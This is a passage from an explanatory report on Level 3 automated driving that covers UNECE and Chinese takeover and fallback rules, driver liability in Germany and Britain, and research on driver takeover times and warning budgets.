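The regulation therefore makes the car responsible for sudden obstacles. At any operating speed, the car must be able to stop for a stationary vehicle, a stationary road user or a blocked lane. If a collision is imminent, it must carry out an emergency manoeuvre, braking fully if necessary, and continue driving afterwards. On a slippery road, it must lower its maximum speed to suit the braking available. If it could brake at only 3 metres per second squared, for example, it would have to slow to about 100 km/h to keep the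 same half-second margin within 150 metres.

The rules for vehicles that cut in involve even shorter times. The system must avoid a collision if the other vehicle's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds and, once its front tyre is 30 centimetres over the lane line,

time to collision > speed difference ÷ (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

For a vehicle travelling 36 km/h (10 metres per second) slower, the limit is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of about 12 metres, which leaves too little time for a takeover request to help.

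In a defined test case, a car travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid hitting an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses its path. At higher speeds, it need only have strategies to reduce the potential for a collision. UNECE recognises that a system may not be able to avoid every sudden hazard, but forbids it to switch itself off in such cases, so the car can't hand control to the driver just before an unavoidable crash.

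The same problem occurs at 60 km/h. The car travels 201 metres during the full sequence, but the required detection range is 46 metres, so the car would reach an obstacle at the edge of that range before the warning had to escalate.

The full handover therefore suits events that the car can predict from much further away than its sensors are required to reach. A map can show the motorway exit several kilometres ahead, and a traffic service may report roadworks. Slowing down during the request also shortens the total distance needed to stop. If the car brakes gently at 1 metre per second squared for the ten seconds, it covers 311 metres and slows to 94 km/h. It then needs another 85 metres to stop, so the total falls from 524 to 396 metres. However, braking during the request leaves the car moving much more slowly than the traffic behind it.

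UNECE's example of a load falling from a lorry shows why the regulation needs both mechanisms. The system should request a takeover when it detects the load, but if the load lands close in front, the car must brake or steer round it before the driver can be expected to help. The driver takes over afterwards if the system still can't handle the road ahead.

### The dangers of stopping

A minimum risk manoeuvre can leave a stationary car in a lane where other vehicles are travelling at motorway speed. A driver approaching from behind at 130 km/h, who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 7 metres per second squared, needs about 147 metres to stop. On a clear, straight road, the hazard lights should give the driver enough warning. But a driver following a van that pulls out at the last moment may see the stopped car much too late.

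A car whose system is limited to 60 km/h will often be surrounded by slow traffic, which makes a stop in its lane less dangerous at first. But the end of a traffic jam may have caused the takeover request, in which case the car would stop just as the vehicles around it were speeding up.

Moving to the hard shoulder reduces the risk of being hit from behind, but the lane change has its own risks. In an ordinary lane change, the car should not force an approaching vehicle to brake harder than 3 metres per second squared. UNECE accepts a tighter lane change during a minimum risk manoeuvre so that the car can stop in a better place. The braking limit rises to 3.7, and when the car is moving towards the hard shoulder or a slower lane, the gap to the vehicle behind may shrink to half a second instead of one. If the hard shoulder is too narrow, the car may stop on the lane marking, with part of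 it still in the traffic lane.

Continuing to drive would usually be more dangerous than stopping, since the system may be at its limit and the driver may be asleep or ill. The minimum risk manoeuvre keeps risk as low as possible at that moment, but the car may still stop in an unsafe place.

No regulator or manufacturer appears to have published how often Level 3 cars perform these manoeuvres, or how many end in a live lane. The closest thing to a usage figure is in a note in Regulation 157 on how many entries the recorder should hold, which equates 2,500 time-stamped entries with six months' use. That is roughly 14 a day, but it includes routine events such as switching the system on and off.

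GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) summarises a British proposal from May 2026 that may lead to better data. It would make manufacturers report critical incidents to the authority that approved the car, which would then have 14 days to share the information with other authorities. The reports would be useful for judging the fallback only if they included uneventful stops as well as crashes, and the distance cars had driven at Level 3.

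### The newer UN rules

In June 2026, UNECE's vehicle-rules forum adopted two texts, Global Technical Regulation 26 and UN Regulation 185, that cover automated driving much more broadly than Regulation 157. Their technical content is largely the same, but they belong to different treaties. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that countries in the treaty for global regulations are expected to start bringing such a regulation into national law, in whole or in part, and to give reasons if they decide they cannot. Under Regulation 185, a country officially approves each type of vehicle, and other participating countries recognise that approval.

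Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the text on 30 July, which gave them six months to object. It will take effect unless more than a fifth of them object.

The new rules rely less on fixed numbers. The co-chair of the drafting group said they depend more on safety management, monitoring in service and the "safety case" than on pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough to sell. For example, Regulation 157 sets a ten-second minimum for the warning, but under the new rules a manufacturer might have to show why its warning gives drivers enough time. This lets the warning suit the vehicle and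 the road, but the outcome depends more on how well the authorities examine the evidence.

*The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, says that a system which needs a fallback user must check that the person is ready before transferring control. If nobody is available or the person does not respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", the new term for the state that a minimum risk manoeuvre is meant to reach. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records a May 2026 proposal to put the familiar deceleration figure of 4 metres per second squared into an annex of the global regulation.

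In October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council submitted proposals to tighten the new handover provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The car would have to suspend its own entertainment when the handover starts, warn the user through more than one sense, and escalate the warnings if the user is not re-engaging. Regulation 157 already contains similar rules, so the new provisions were probably less explicit on these points.

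Other proposals go beyond Regulation 157. The system would reduce its control gradually as the user took over, and could increase it again if the car was not being driven safely. If the user was still not suitably engaged when the available time ran out, the system would cancel the handover and stop the car. The user would also have to respond appropriately to the transfer. An appropriate response is better evidence of readiness than a hand on the wheel and eyes on the road, but it may be much harder to define.

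Meanwhile, a UNECE working party has sent further amendments to Regulation 157 for a vote in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

### China's mandatory standard

China issued GB 44721-2026, its mandatory standard for Levels 3 and 4, on 30 July 2026, and the industry ministry posted it in early August. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the standard applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028.

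China's standard has fallback rules similar to UNECE's. The car must turn on its hazard lights, let the user intervene, and keep the system unavailable until the next start. But China's standard is stricter about where a Level 3 car stops. Every Level 3 system must be able to change lanes during the fallback manoeuvre and aim to stop at the roadside without obstructing traffic. It may stop in its own lane if a severe failure makes the roadside stop unsafe. UNECE's Regulation 157 allows approval of a system that cannot change lanes if it is limited to 60 km/h.

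The Chinese rule addresses the danger of stopping in a live lane, but it requires more sensors and more complicated software in slow-speed systems. It cannot help where there is no roadside space to reach, as in some tunnels and on some bridges.

*Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide, reports that, according to the ministry, China's standard covers the core technical requirements of the UN's new Global Technical Regulation 26 and adds more detailed national ones. The standard requires the system to be at least as safe as a qualified and attentive driver.

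### What the recorder shows

Regulation 157 requires a Level 3 car to record takeover requests and their causes, when the system was switched on or off, and how the driver took over, for instance by steering or pressing the button. The car must also record emergency manoeuvres, minimum risk manoeuvres, severe failures, detected collisions, and any time the system weakened or blocked the driver's input.

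The recorded times need to be accurate only to within one second. That is good enough for most crashes, but it may leave doubt about a crash that happens just as control changes. Entries with the same time must still show the order in which they occurred. The car must also make the last 30 seconds of entries before a crash available alongside data from its ordinary crash recorder. Thirty seconds is long enough to cover the whole 19-second sequence.

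The required log does not record where the driver was looking or whether she understood the situation. An entry that she took over by steering could describe a well-judged manoeuvre or a panicked swerve. The May 2026 proposal for the new global regulation would also require images from seven seconds before to seven seconds after a recorded event. These might show what the car was facing, but they would start too late to cover the beginning of a ten-second request.

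### Who is legally responsible

UNECE's vehicle rules govern how the car behaves, while national law determines whether the driver can be prosecuted and who pays for the damage. Countries differ most in how they treat the period before and during a takeover request.

| | Germany | Great Britain, under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Before a request | She is still the driver in law; she may turn away from the traffic but must stay alert enough to take over | She is a "user-in-charge", with immunity from prosecution for how the car drives |
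| During a request | She must take over without delay | Her immunity continues until she takes control or the transition period ends |
| After she takes over | She has a driver's ordinary duties | She has a driver's ordinary duties |
| If she does not respond | She may have breached her duty to take over | She loses her immunity when the period ends |

Germany's Road Traffic Act has allowed Level 3 driving since 2017. The driver must take over without delay when the system asks, and also when obvious circumstances show that the system can no longer operate as intended. The Act does not define "without delay" in seconds. A driver who takes a moment to look around before steering is not necessarily at fault, but one who finishes reading an article first may be. The car's registered keeper is generally liable for injuries and damage regardless of fault, and the driver is also liable unless she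 can show that she was not to blame. The injured person can therefore usually claim without proving that the automation was defective.

The British Act moves more of the responsibility away from the person in the driver's seat. While the system is driving, a company called the authorised self-driving entity, typically the manufacturer, answers to the regulator for how the car behaves. The user keeps other duties, such as making sure the car is insured. Under an earlier Act, from 2018, the insurer compensates people injured when an automated car causes a crash while driving itself, and can then try to recover the cost from whoever was responsible. The government plans to have the full system running in the second half of 2027.

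China may go further in protecting the user from traffic penalties. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* describes a draft road traffic law, published in August 2026, that would hold the manufacturer or importer responsible for traffic violations committed while the automated system was active. A company that blamed another cause would have to prove it. The draft has not become law.

The British approach gives users a clear rule, but it puts a driver who responds quickly at a disadvantage. If she takes the wheel two seconds into a ten-second request, she gives up eight seconds of immunity and becomes responsible for traffic she has barely seen. Waiting until the ninth second would protect her for longer and might give her time to look around first. Few drivers will think about this when an alarm sounds, but a court may have to decide how well someone should drive in the first seconds after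 taking over.

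## How long drivers take to resume control, and how well they then drive

Drivers can have their hands on the wheel within two seconds of a takeover request and still know very little about the traffic around them. Most takeover experiments have timed how soon drivers act, while fewer have measured what drivers understand by then or how well they go on to drive, although these may matter more for avoiding a crash.

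### The steps of a takeover

Suppose the commuter is typing a message when the request comes. She has to notice the signal, stop typing, look up, put down the phone, take hold of the wheel and move a foot to the pedals. She also has to work out what the traffic is doing, decide whether to brake, steer or carry on as before, and act. These steps overlap, and their order varies. Pipkorn (2022), in *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving*, found that drivers on a test track and on public roads differed in when they looked at the instruments, gripped the wheel, switched off the automation and moved their feet.

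In a 2013 simulator experiment by Christian Gold and colleagues, drivers looked away from their other task after 0.5 seconds on average, put their hands on the wheel after 1.5 seconds, and looked in a mirror after about 3 seconds, according to *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (Lu, Coster and de Winter, 2017). *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reports that drivers in the same experiment first steered or braked after 2.1 seconds when they had five seconds' warning, and after 2.9 seconds when they had seven. On average, then, drivers began to steer or brake slightly before they first looked in a mirror.

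Drivers get their hands back on the wheel before they understand what is happening on the road, because reaching for the wheel is much the same movement in any traffic. Liang and colleagues cite two studies in which the time drivers took to get their hands and feet ready barely changed from one traffic situation to another. How long drivers take to understand the situation depends more on the scene. They have to look in several places in turn, and a single glance shows where a car is but not how fast it is moving.

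Drivers can resume control quickly and still drive less well. Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020), in *Take over! A video-clip study measuring attention, situation awareness, and decision-making*, describe an experiment by Zeeb, Buchner and Schrauf in which drivers quickly looked at the road and put their hands on the wheel. But those who had been busy with another task took longer to process the situation and strayed further from the middle of the lane.

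### How long it takes to understand the traffic

Lu and colleagues at Delft University of Technology tried to measure how situation awareness builds up. They showed 34 people, aged 20 to 31, animated clips of a three-lane motorway as seen from the driver's seat, including the mirrors. Each clip lasted between 1 and 20 seconds and had four or six other cars nearby. When it ended, participants placed the cars on a bird's-eye plan and marked each one as faster than their own car, slower, or the same speed.

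Participants could tell which lanes the cars were in after three seconds. Their counts of the cars stopped improving significantly at about 7 seconds, and their estimates of where the cars were at about 12. Their judgements of speed were still improving between 12 and 20 seconds. Their eye movements followed a matching pattern. They first divided their attention about equally between the road ahead and the mirrors, then settled mainly on the road. Lu and colleagues suggest that people first work out where the cars are and only then follow individual ones.

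The table lists these results with the response times from Gold's experiment. The times come from different people doing different tasks, so they show the order of events, not the course of any single takeover.

| What the driver has done | Seconds | Distance travelled at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Looked away from the other task | 0.5 | 18 m |
| Put her hands on the wheel | 1.5 | 54 m |
| Begun to steer or brake | 2.1 to 2.9 | 76 to 104 m |
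| Looked in a mirror | About 3 | 108 m |
| Counted the nearby cars | About 7 | 253 m |
| Worked out where they are | Up to 12 | 433 m |
| Judged their relative speeds | 20 or more | 722 m |

The figure for speed comes from clips in which no car was more than 9 km/h faster or slower than the viewer's own. A car 50 metres behind and closing at 9 km/h is 47.5 metres away a second later and looks only about 5% bigger in the mirror. A car closing at 40 km/h would be much easier to notice, so the figure may not apply to larger speed differences.

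Other features of the experiment suggest that the times are too short. The participants came from an engineering university, knew that a test was coming and had no phone to put down. But they had to reproduce every car, whereas a driver can often ignore those well behind her. They also judged their own awareness poorly, since those who felt short of time did not reliably do worse.

The 2020 experiment added a hazard to some clips. The car ahead braked to a stop in the viewer's lane, and other cars sometimes blocked the lane to the left, the right or both. The 32 participants had to choose whether to steer left, steer right, only brake or not take over. The hazard made little difference to how well they rebuilt the scene, except in one-second clips, where it seems to have kept them from looking in the rear-view mirror.

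Lu and colleagues found that even after watching a hazard develop for nine seconds, participants made the correct decision only 75% of the time. Random choices would have been correct about 31% of the time over the full set of hazard clips. They also found that participants who rebuilt the scene accurately were only somewhat more likely to choose correctly, so a good decision depends on more than knowing where the cars are.

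In a simulator experiment reported in Samuel, Borowsky and colleagues' *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control* (2016), drivers needed at least eight seconds' warning to spot a possible pedestrian hazard as reliably as when driving manually.

### What researchers count as takeover time

Takeover time runs from the takeover request to the driver's first deliberate steering or pedal input. Researchers usually count an input as deliberate once the steering wheel has turned more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal has moved more than 10% of its travel.

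Some researchers measure this interval differently. The international standard ISO 21959 ends it at the start of manual driving, a phrase that Liang and colleagues found researchers read in two ways. Some end the interval when the driver is physically ready, for example when her hands are on the wheel or she presses a button, and others when she consciously controls the car.

Suppose the commuter grips the wheel after 1.5 seconds, presses the manual-driving button after 1.8 and turns the wheel past 2 degrees after 2.9 seconds. Any of these could be counted as the takeover time, yet the longest is almost twice the shortest. Comparing two warning sounds would be meaningless if one experiment timed the grip and the other timed the turn.

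The 2-degree rule can also give misleading times. On a straight, empty road, a driver may be in full control for several seconds before she needs to turn the wheel that far, so she would count as slow. A startled driver who jerks the wheel would count as quick. The rule works best when something is blocking the lane, because every driver then has to steer or brake.

Another problem is that drivers who never respond have no takeover time, so the average leaves them out and looks better than it should.

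### The average, and what it hides

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) has the largest collection of measurements, with 520 takeover times from 129 experiments and 4,556 participants. Each figure is the mean or median for a group of drivers under one set of conditions. These figures average 2.72 seconds and range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

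Much of that range reflects what researchers asked people to do, so averaging times from such different tasks is not very informative. In the experiment with the longest time, drivers had a 60-second countdown and took over about 20 seconds into it. In another experiment, participants had to brake when they saw a bright red stop sign, and took 0.87 seconds.

Drivers also take longer to resume control when they have more time to do so. Zhang and colleagues summarise an earlier review by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, which compared takeover times with the time budget, meaning the time between the takeover request and the moment the car would reach the system boundary. With budgets of 3, 4, 6 and 7 seconds, drivers took an average of 1.14, 2.05, 2.69 and 3.04 seconds to take over. Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing how fast drivers can respond from how fast they see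 a reason to, a distinction the psychologist Heikki Summala drew for ordinary braking. A driver with time to spare may check her mirrors and adjust her seat before taking over.

Eriksson and Stanton then tested takeovers with no emergency. *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving* (Eriksson, 2017) describes the simulator, in which an icon and a computer-generated voice asked drivers to resume control. Drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, according to EE World, a trade publication. Eriksson and Stanton warned against designing routine handovers around data from critical situations, because drivers might then get too little notice.

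Neither emergency nor unhurried takeover experiments measure how long drivers need to resume control. In an emergency, people act before they understand the scene. When there is no emergency, some take longer than they need, so a driver who took 25 seconds might have managed in five. The unhurried times are still closer to what can be expected at a planned motorway exit, where drivers would often exceed a three-second limit set by the system.

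### What lengthens or shortens the time

Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment, which is the best way to isolate a single cause. The table gives the average differences, with an asterisk on those based on five or fewer experiments.

| Change in conditions | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| A long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s |
| A device in the driver's hand | +1.33 s |
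| Eyes closed beforehand instead of alert* | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic nearby* | +0.49 s |
| A visual task that leaves the hands free | +0.29 s |
| A request the driver could anticipate* | −0.54 s |
| A takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s |
| The second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone* | −1.41 s |

They also fitted a statistical model to all 520 times. Its starting point is an urgent takeover at Level 3 or above, with a warning sound, a visual task that leaves the hands free, and no other road users to consider. The model puts the average for this case at 2.15 seconds. Each change then multiplies the time. Holding a device multiplies it by 1.26, and having to consider other road users by 1.20, so a driver with both takes

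2.15 × 1.26 × 1.20 = 3.25 seconds

If the situation is not urgent, the time is multiplied by a further 1.59 and comes to about 5.2 seconds.

Holding a phone delays a driver's takeover far more than watching a film on a fixed screen, presumably because the driver has to put the phone down first. Zhang and colleagues conclude that drivers should not use handheld devices if an urgent takeover is possible. The UN rule on suspending the car's own screens therefore does not cover handheld phones, the greater cause of delay.

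Findings differ on which kinds of task delay drivers most. In two experiments, tasks for the eyes and hands delayed drivers more than listening or thinking tasks did, but in a third there was no significant difference. In an experiment by Yoon and colleagues (tabulated by Liang and colleagues), people watching a video took over slightly sooner than people having a phone conversation, with all seven warning signals.

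**Traffic and age.** Moritz Körber and colleagues (2016) tested younger and older drivers in three densities of traffic, with and without a phone conversation. Every driver had seven seconds before the car would reach an obstacle. These are their average takeover times in seconds, as Liang and colleagues report them.

| Traffic | Younger, no task | Younger, on the phone | Older, no task | Older, on the phone |
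|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 2.58 | 2.76 | 2.41 | 2.62 |
| Medium | 3.32 | 3.70 | 3.41 | 3.25 |
| Heavy | 3.52 | 3.66 | 3.41 | 3.56 |

Going from light to medium traffic added about 0.8 seconds to the time drivers took to resume control, probably because they had to check whether the next lane was free. Heavy traffic added only 0.1 seconds more. The phone conversation added about 0.15 seconds. The older drivers were, if anything, slightly quicker than the younger ones.

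Other experiments contradict parts of this. One found no effect of traffic. In another, by Li and colleagues, drivers read until they received a non-urgent request to take over, and older drivers took 4.33 seconds while younger drivers took 3.61. Zhang and colleagues found no clear effect of age across six experiments, which is surprising because simple reactions slow with age. Older drivers may compensate by becoming less absorbed in the other task, or by taking over promptly even when they have time to wait. They may not be able to keep compensating as they get older, and researchers have called for tests of drivers over 80.

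Sound and vibration work better than a visual signal alone for telling drivers to take over, but adding more kinds of signal helps little. In Yoon's experiment, participants on the phone took 2.56 seconds to resume control with a visual signal and 2.11 seconds with a visual signal and a sound. Adding vibration to these two did not make them faster.

Drowsiness is the least studied of the factors that should matter most. Zhang and colleagues had to leave both drowsiness and the length of the automated drive out of their model because so few experiments recorded either. Asking drivers to close their eyes during an experiment also poorly reproduces falling asleep after an hour on the motorway.

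Drivers respond about a second sooner the second time they are asked to take over. Because 92 of the 129 experiments tested the same people under several conditions, the published averages describe drivers who had often just practised. An owner whose car has not asked her to take over for two months is more like a participant in her first trial, and probably takes longer than the average of 2.72 seconds.

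Gold, Happee and Bengler (2018), in *Modeling take-over performance in level 3 conditionally automated vehicles*, reached partly different conclusions from 753 takeovers. The time available, traffic density and practice strongly affected performance, but non-driving tasks and age explained little. Their model of these takeovers accurately predicted takeover times in another 729 takeovers from five other experiments. All the experiments used to build the model had the same scene, with two crashed vehicles blocking the lane, so the weak effect of non-driving tasks may not hold in other situations.

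### Why the slowest drivers matter more than the average

Takeover times are skewed, with most drivers responding fairly quickly and a few taking far longer. The crashes are likely to involve those few, so an average of 2.72 seconds does not show that three seconds is enough.

Suppose two cars both have an average takeover time of 3 seconds, but the standard deviation is 1 second in the first car and 2 seconds in the second. If the times follow a lognormal distribution, a common shape for skewed data, the second car will have far more late takeovers.

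| In 10,000 takeovers | Standard deviation 1 s | Standard deviation 2 s |
|---|---|---|
| Later than 7 seconds | 28 | 445 |
| Later than 10 seconds | Fewer than 1 | 110 |

Two cars with the same average takeover time may not be equally safe, because the times may vary more in one than in the other. The average is still a partial guide to this variation, since Zhang and colleagues found that conditions with longer average times also tended to have more widely spread times (a correlation of 0.82). Something that slows the typical driver, such as holding a phone, will probably slow the slowest drivers even more.

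But the experiments, many with about 20 participants, are too small to show the very slow takeovers that happen once in 10,000. The slowest drivers may also be slow for different reasons from the rest. Some may be asleep, for example, and a curve fitted to alert volunteers cannot predict when a sleeping driver will wake. Zhang and colleagues therefore say that their results cannot establish a safe time budget.

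### How well drivers drive after taking over

In Gold's 2013 experiment, drivers given five seconds' warning responded sooner than those given seven, but braked and steered more abruptly. Drivers tend to take over faster in urgent situations, so a short takeover time can indicate danger rather than skill.

Researchers judge how well drivers perform after taking over mainly from the car's movements. One common measure is the minimum time to collision. Time to collision is how long the car would take to hit the obstacle if it kept closing at its current speed, and the minimum is the lowest value reached. A car travelling at 15 metres per second towards a stationary lorry 30 metres away has a time to collision of two seconds. Other measures are the hardest braking, the largest steering angle and how far the car strays from the middle of its lane.

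Measures of how well a driver takes over can conflict. A driver who brakes hard may score well on time to collision with the lorry in front, but the van behind may run into her. Liang and colleagues found 38 indicators of how a takeover turned out and no agreed standard among them. Two experiments can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same warning if one counts near misses and the other counts harsh braking.

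Steering may also stay unsteady well after the switch. Lu and colleagues cite simulator studies from 1998 and 2014 which suggest that drivers can take 20 or even 40 seconds to regain fully stable control. At 130 km/h, a car travels more than 1.4 kilometres in 40 seconds. An experiment that stops recording once the driver has passed the obstacle would miss most of this period.

### Nine takeovers in Delft

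Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025), in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, measured both how quickly drivers took over and how well they then drove. Their 57 participants drove a fixed simulator with three screens on a two-lane motorway at 100 km/h. Each took over nine times, once for every combination of three traffic densities (0, 10 or 20 vehicles per kilometre) and three versions of a memory task. Participants watched a blue box move around a screen and pressed a button when it returned to an earlier position. In the hardest version, they had to remember its position two steps back.

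Between 30 and 60 seconds into each drive, three beeps and a text message signaled the driver to take over. The car was then seven seconds from a crash scene in its lane, so the driver had to change lanes. Of 513 takeovers, 466 produced usable data. Those excluded included some in which drivers took control before the request or forgot to press the button that switched to manual driving.

Liang and colleagues studied what distinguishes good takeovers from bad ones. Their first models predicted each result from the driver's characteristics, such as age, experience and driving style. They then added measures of either situation awareness or "spare capacity", which is how capable the driver felt minus how demanding the driver found the task. Both sets of measures also included data on where the driver looked. The table shows how much each addition reduced the models' typical error. An asterisk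 marks changes too small to distinguish from chance.

| Result | Adding situation awareness | Adding spare capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Time to press the button | 9% | 3%* |
| Time to look at the road | 10% | 1%* |
| Takeover time | 6% | 12% |
| Largest steering angle | 3%* | 10% |
| Hardest acceleration | 1%* | 14% |
| Hardest braking | 3%* | 13% |
| Minimum time to collision | None* | 3%* |

Drivers who were more alert and aware looked up and pressed the button sooner, but awareness barely predicted how smoothly they then drove. Drivers with less spare capacity took longer to begin steering or braking, and then steered, accelerated and braked harder. This supports treating how quickly drivers respond and how well they then drive as separate problems, because a warning that makes drivers look at the road sooner may not help those who then feel overwhelmed.

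But the finding about spare capacity is weaker than it looks, because drivers rated their own capability after each takeover. Someone who had just swerved and braked hard would naturally call the task difficult, so the poor takeover may have caused the low rating, rather than low capacity causing the poor takeover. A car also could not use such a rating, because it would come only after the takeover.

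Drivers' satisfaction with their own performance was a poor guide to its quality. The most satisfied drivers tended to be confident and comfortable with risk, and to check their mirrors only briefly. Even the best model of takeover time was typically off by 1.1 seconds, a large error when drivers had only seven seconds to take over. Nobody had been in automated mode for more than a minute, so the experiment could not show how an hour of automated driving affects drivers.

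### From the simulator to the road

Nearly all these results come from simulators. Only five of the 129 experiments that Zhang and colleagues collected used a real car. Simulators let researchers repeat the same emergency exactly and safely, but participants know they cannot be hurt, so they may take the takeover request less seriously and respond more slowly than on a road, or take risks afterwards that they would normally avoid. A fixed simulator also lacks the forces that drivers use to judge how hard they are braking or turning.

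More realistic simulators do not seem to change takeover times much. Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference in average takeover time between desktop screens and a group that combined moving simulators with real cars, though that group included too few real cars to show whether times in simulators match those in real cars. They suggest that simulator studies may show the correct direction of an effect even if the number of seconds is wrong. For example, holding a phone should also delay drivers on a real motorway, but perhaps not by 1.33 seconds.

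Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 takeovers in real cars, reported by four manufacturers, which took 1.14 seconds on average, less than half the 2.72 seconds from the experiments. The comparison is not a fair test of simulators, because prototypes normally carry trained test drivers who are watching the road and ought to be quicker than a volunteer with a memory task. The manufacturers' averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, so the cars, drivers or ways of measuring must have differed greatly.

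The experiments that Pipkorn describes, in which a hidden human driver stood in for the automation, are better evidence about ordinary drivers. All the participants responded to the takeover requests and, once they were driving, to the hazards that followed. Pipkorn could not confirm the severe delays and poor evasive driving that simulator studies had reported. But the requests came before the hazards appeared, whereas many simulator studies present both at once. The better results may therefore be due to the early warning as much as to the real road.

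Even in real driving, drivers looked at the road ahead less than in ordinary manual driving for up to 15 seconds after the request. Some of their glances away from the road went to the instruments and may have been useful, for example to check that the automation was off. By then, though, most of the drivers would have met any of the usual definitions of having taken over.

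## How much warning to give: fixed and adaptive time budgets

Drivers differ widely in how long they take to resume control, so a carmaker has to decide how early the car should warn them. This warning time, or time budget, can be the same for everyone or vary with the driver and the road. Most experiments have used a fixed budget, very often seven seconds.

### Five seconds against seven

The seven-second figure goes back to *Take over!* (2013), in which Gold, Damböck and colleagues compared five- and seven-second warnings in a moving BMW simulator. Thirty-two BMW employees let the car drive at 120 km/h on a three-lane motorway while they worked on a visually demanding task. After about 14 minutes, the vehicle in front swerved aside, revealing a crash in their lane, and the takeover request sounded at the same moment. Another group drove manually and came upon the same crash without a warning.

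Drivers given seven seconds' warning responded later than those given five, but had more time for the manoeuvre (4.1 seconds compared with 2.9). Three of the drivers given five seconds stopped unnecessarily or swerved onto the hard shoulder. The table shows each driver's highest acceleration in any direction, averaged across drivers, in metres per second squared.

| Time available | After automation | Driving by hand |
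|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 6.8 | 2.9 |
| 7 seconds | 5.7 | 1.8 |

With only 28 drivers in the automated group who had usable data, the drop from 6.8 to 5.7 was too small to distinguish from chance. The gap between automated and manual driving was much clearer, although the manual groups had only five and eight drivers. Even with seven seconds of warning, few drivers looked over their shoulder before changing lanes. Gold and colleagues concluded that automation still impaired drivers at seven seconds, so their study gives little support for treating that much warning as enough.

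Seven seconds nevertheless became the usual laboratory setting. Using the same number makes experiments easier to compare, but doesn't show that seven seconds is safe. Mercedes-Benz chose ten seconds for road use, according to *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*.

### What later tests recommend

Liang and colleagues list 11 tests of fixed budgets, starting with the 2013 test. For tests with a reported average takeover time for each budget, the table lists the times in the same order as the budgets.

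| Year | Budgets tested (s) | Speed (km/h) | Takeover time (s) | Budget recommended (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 5, 7 | 120 | 2.10, 2.89 | At least 7 |
| 2015 | 2, 5, 8 | 72 | Not reported | 5 |
| 2015 | 10 | 100 | 3.5 (median) | 10 |
| 2016 | 7 | 120 | 1.91 to 4.28 | More than 7 |
| 2017 | 4.5, 7.5 | 72 | 2.07, 1.91 | 7.5 |
| 2018 | 3, 6, 10, 15, 30, 60 | Not reported | About 2 to 3 | 10 |
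| 2020 | 4, 7 | 130 | About 1.5 to 3.5 | 7 |
| 2021 | 4, 8 | 110 | 2.28, 2.80 | 8 |
| 2022 | 4, 7 | 97 | 1.75, 1.79 | 7 |
| 2023 | 5, 8, 10 | 64 | 2.05, 2.45, 2.60 | At least 8 |
| 2024 | 3, 7, 11, 15 | 60 | 2.07, 2.98, 3.47, 3.08 | 15 |

The recommendations run from 5 to 15 seconds, partly because the studies differed in their drivers, hazards, speeds and aims. Tanshi and Söffker, whom Liang and colleagues cite, found seven seconds too long at 80 km/h but suitable between 100 and 130 km/h. Some researchers looked for the safest takeover, while Wan and Wu, in the 2018 test, looked for one that was efficient as well as safe. Older people told Yin and Pan that they preferred 45 seconds to 15.

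Another problem with these recommendations is that in eight of the 11 tests, the recommended budget was at least as long as the longest one tested. A team that compares four seconds with seven can find that seven is better, but not whether ten would be better still. The tests are therefore fairly good evidence that three or four seconds is too short, but much weaker evidence about how long is enough.

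### Why more time usually helps

Drivers tend to take over later when they have a longer time budget, but the delay is usually smaller than the extra time. In *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues cite a review in which drivers without time pressure took between 2.1 and 3.5 seconds longer to resume control. Another review, by McDonald and colleagues, estimated that each extra second of budget adds 0.27 seconds to takeover time. At that rate, a driver given five more seconds takes over 1.35 seconds later but has 3.65 more seconds to check her mirrors, pick a gap and steer gently.

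The slowing is not inevitable. Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza (2022), in *It's about time!*, tested warnings of 9 and 18 seconds on a Swedish test track, with a hidden driver simulating the automation. After half an hour, participants received a takeover request and had to press two buttons on the wheel to switch the automation off. The car in front later pulled aside, revealing a stationary balloon car three seconds ahead.

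Doubling the warning time added only about 0.6 seconds to the average time drivers took to switch off the automation, from 4.4 to 5.0 seconds, and that difference was uncertain. McDonald's figure would have predicted an extra 2.4 seconds. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that drivers in most simulator studies can wait until the hazard looks urgent, whereas those on the track had only the request to respond to.

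The drivers warned early also began to steer away sooner, 3.2 seconds before reaching the obstacle instead of 2.5. Twelve of these 16 drivers had noticed the obstacle before the car in front moved, compared with six of the 17 who were warned late. Some of that advantage came from the shape of the road, because the obstacle was briefly visible from a crest about 11 seconds away, when only the drivers warned early had been told to take over. Nobody in either group hit the obstacle.

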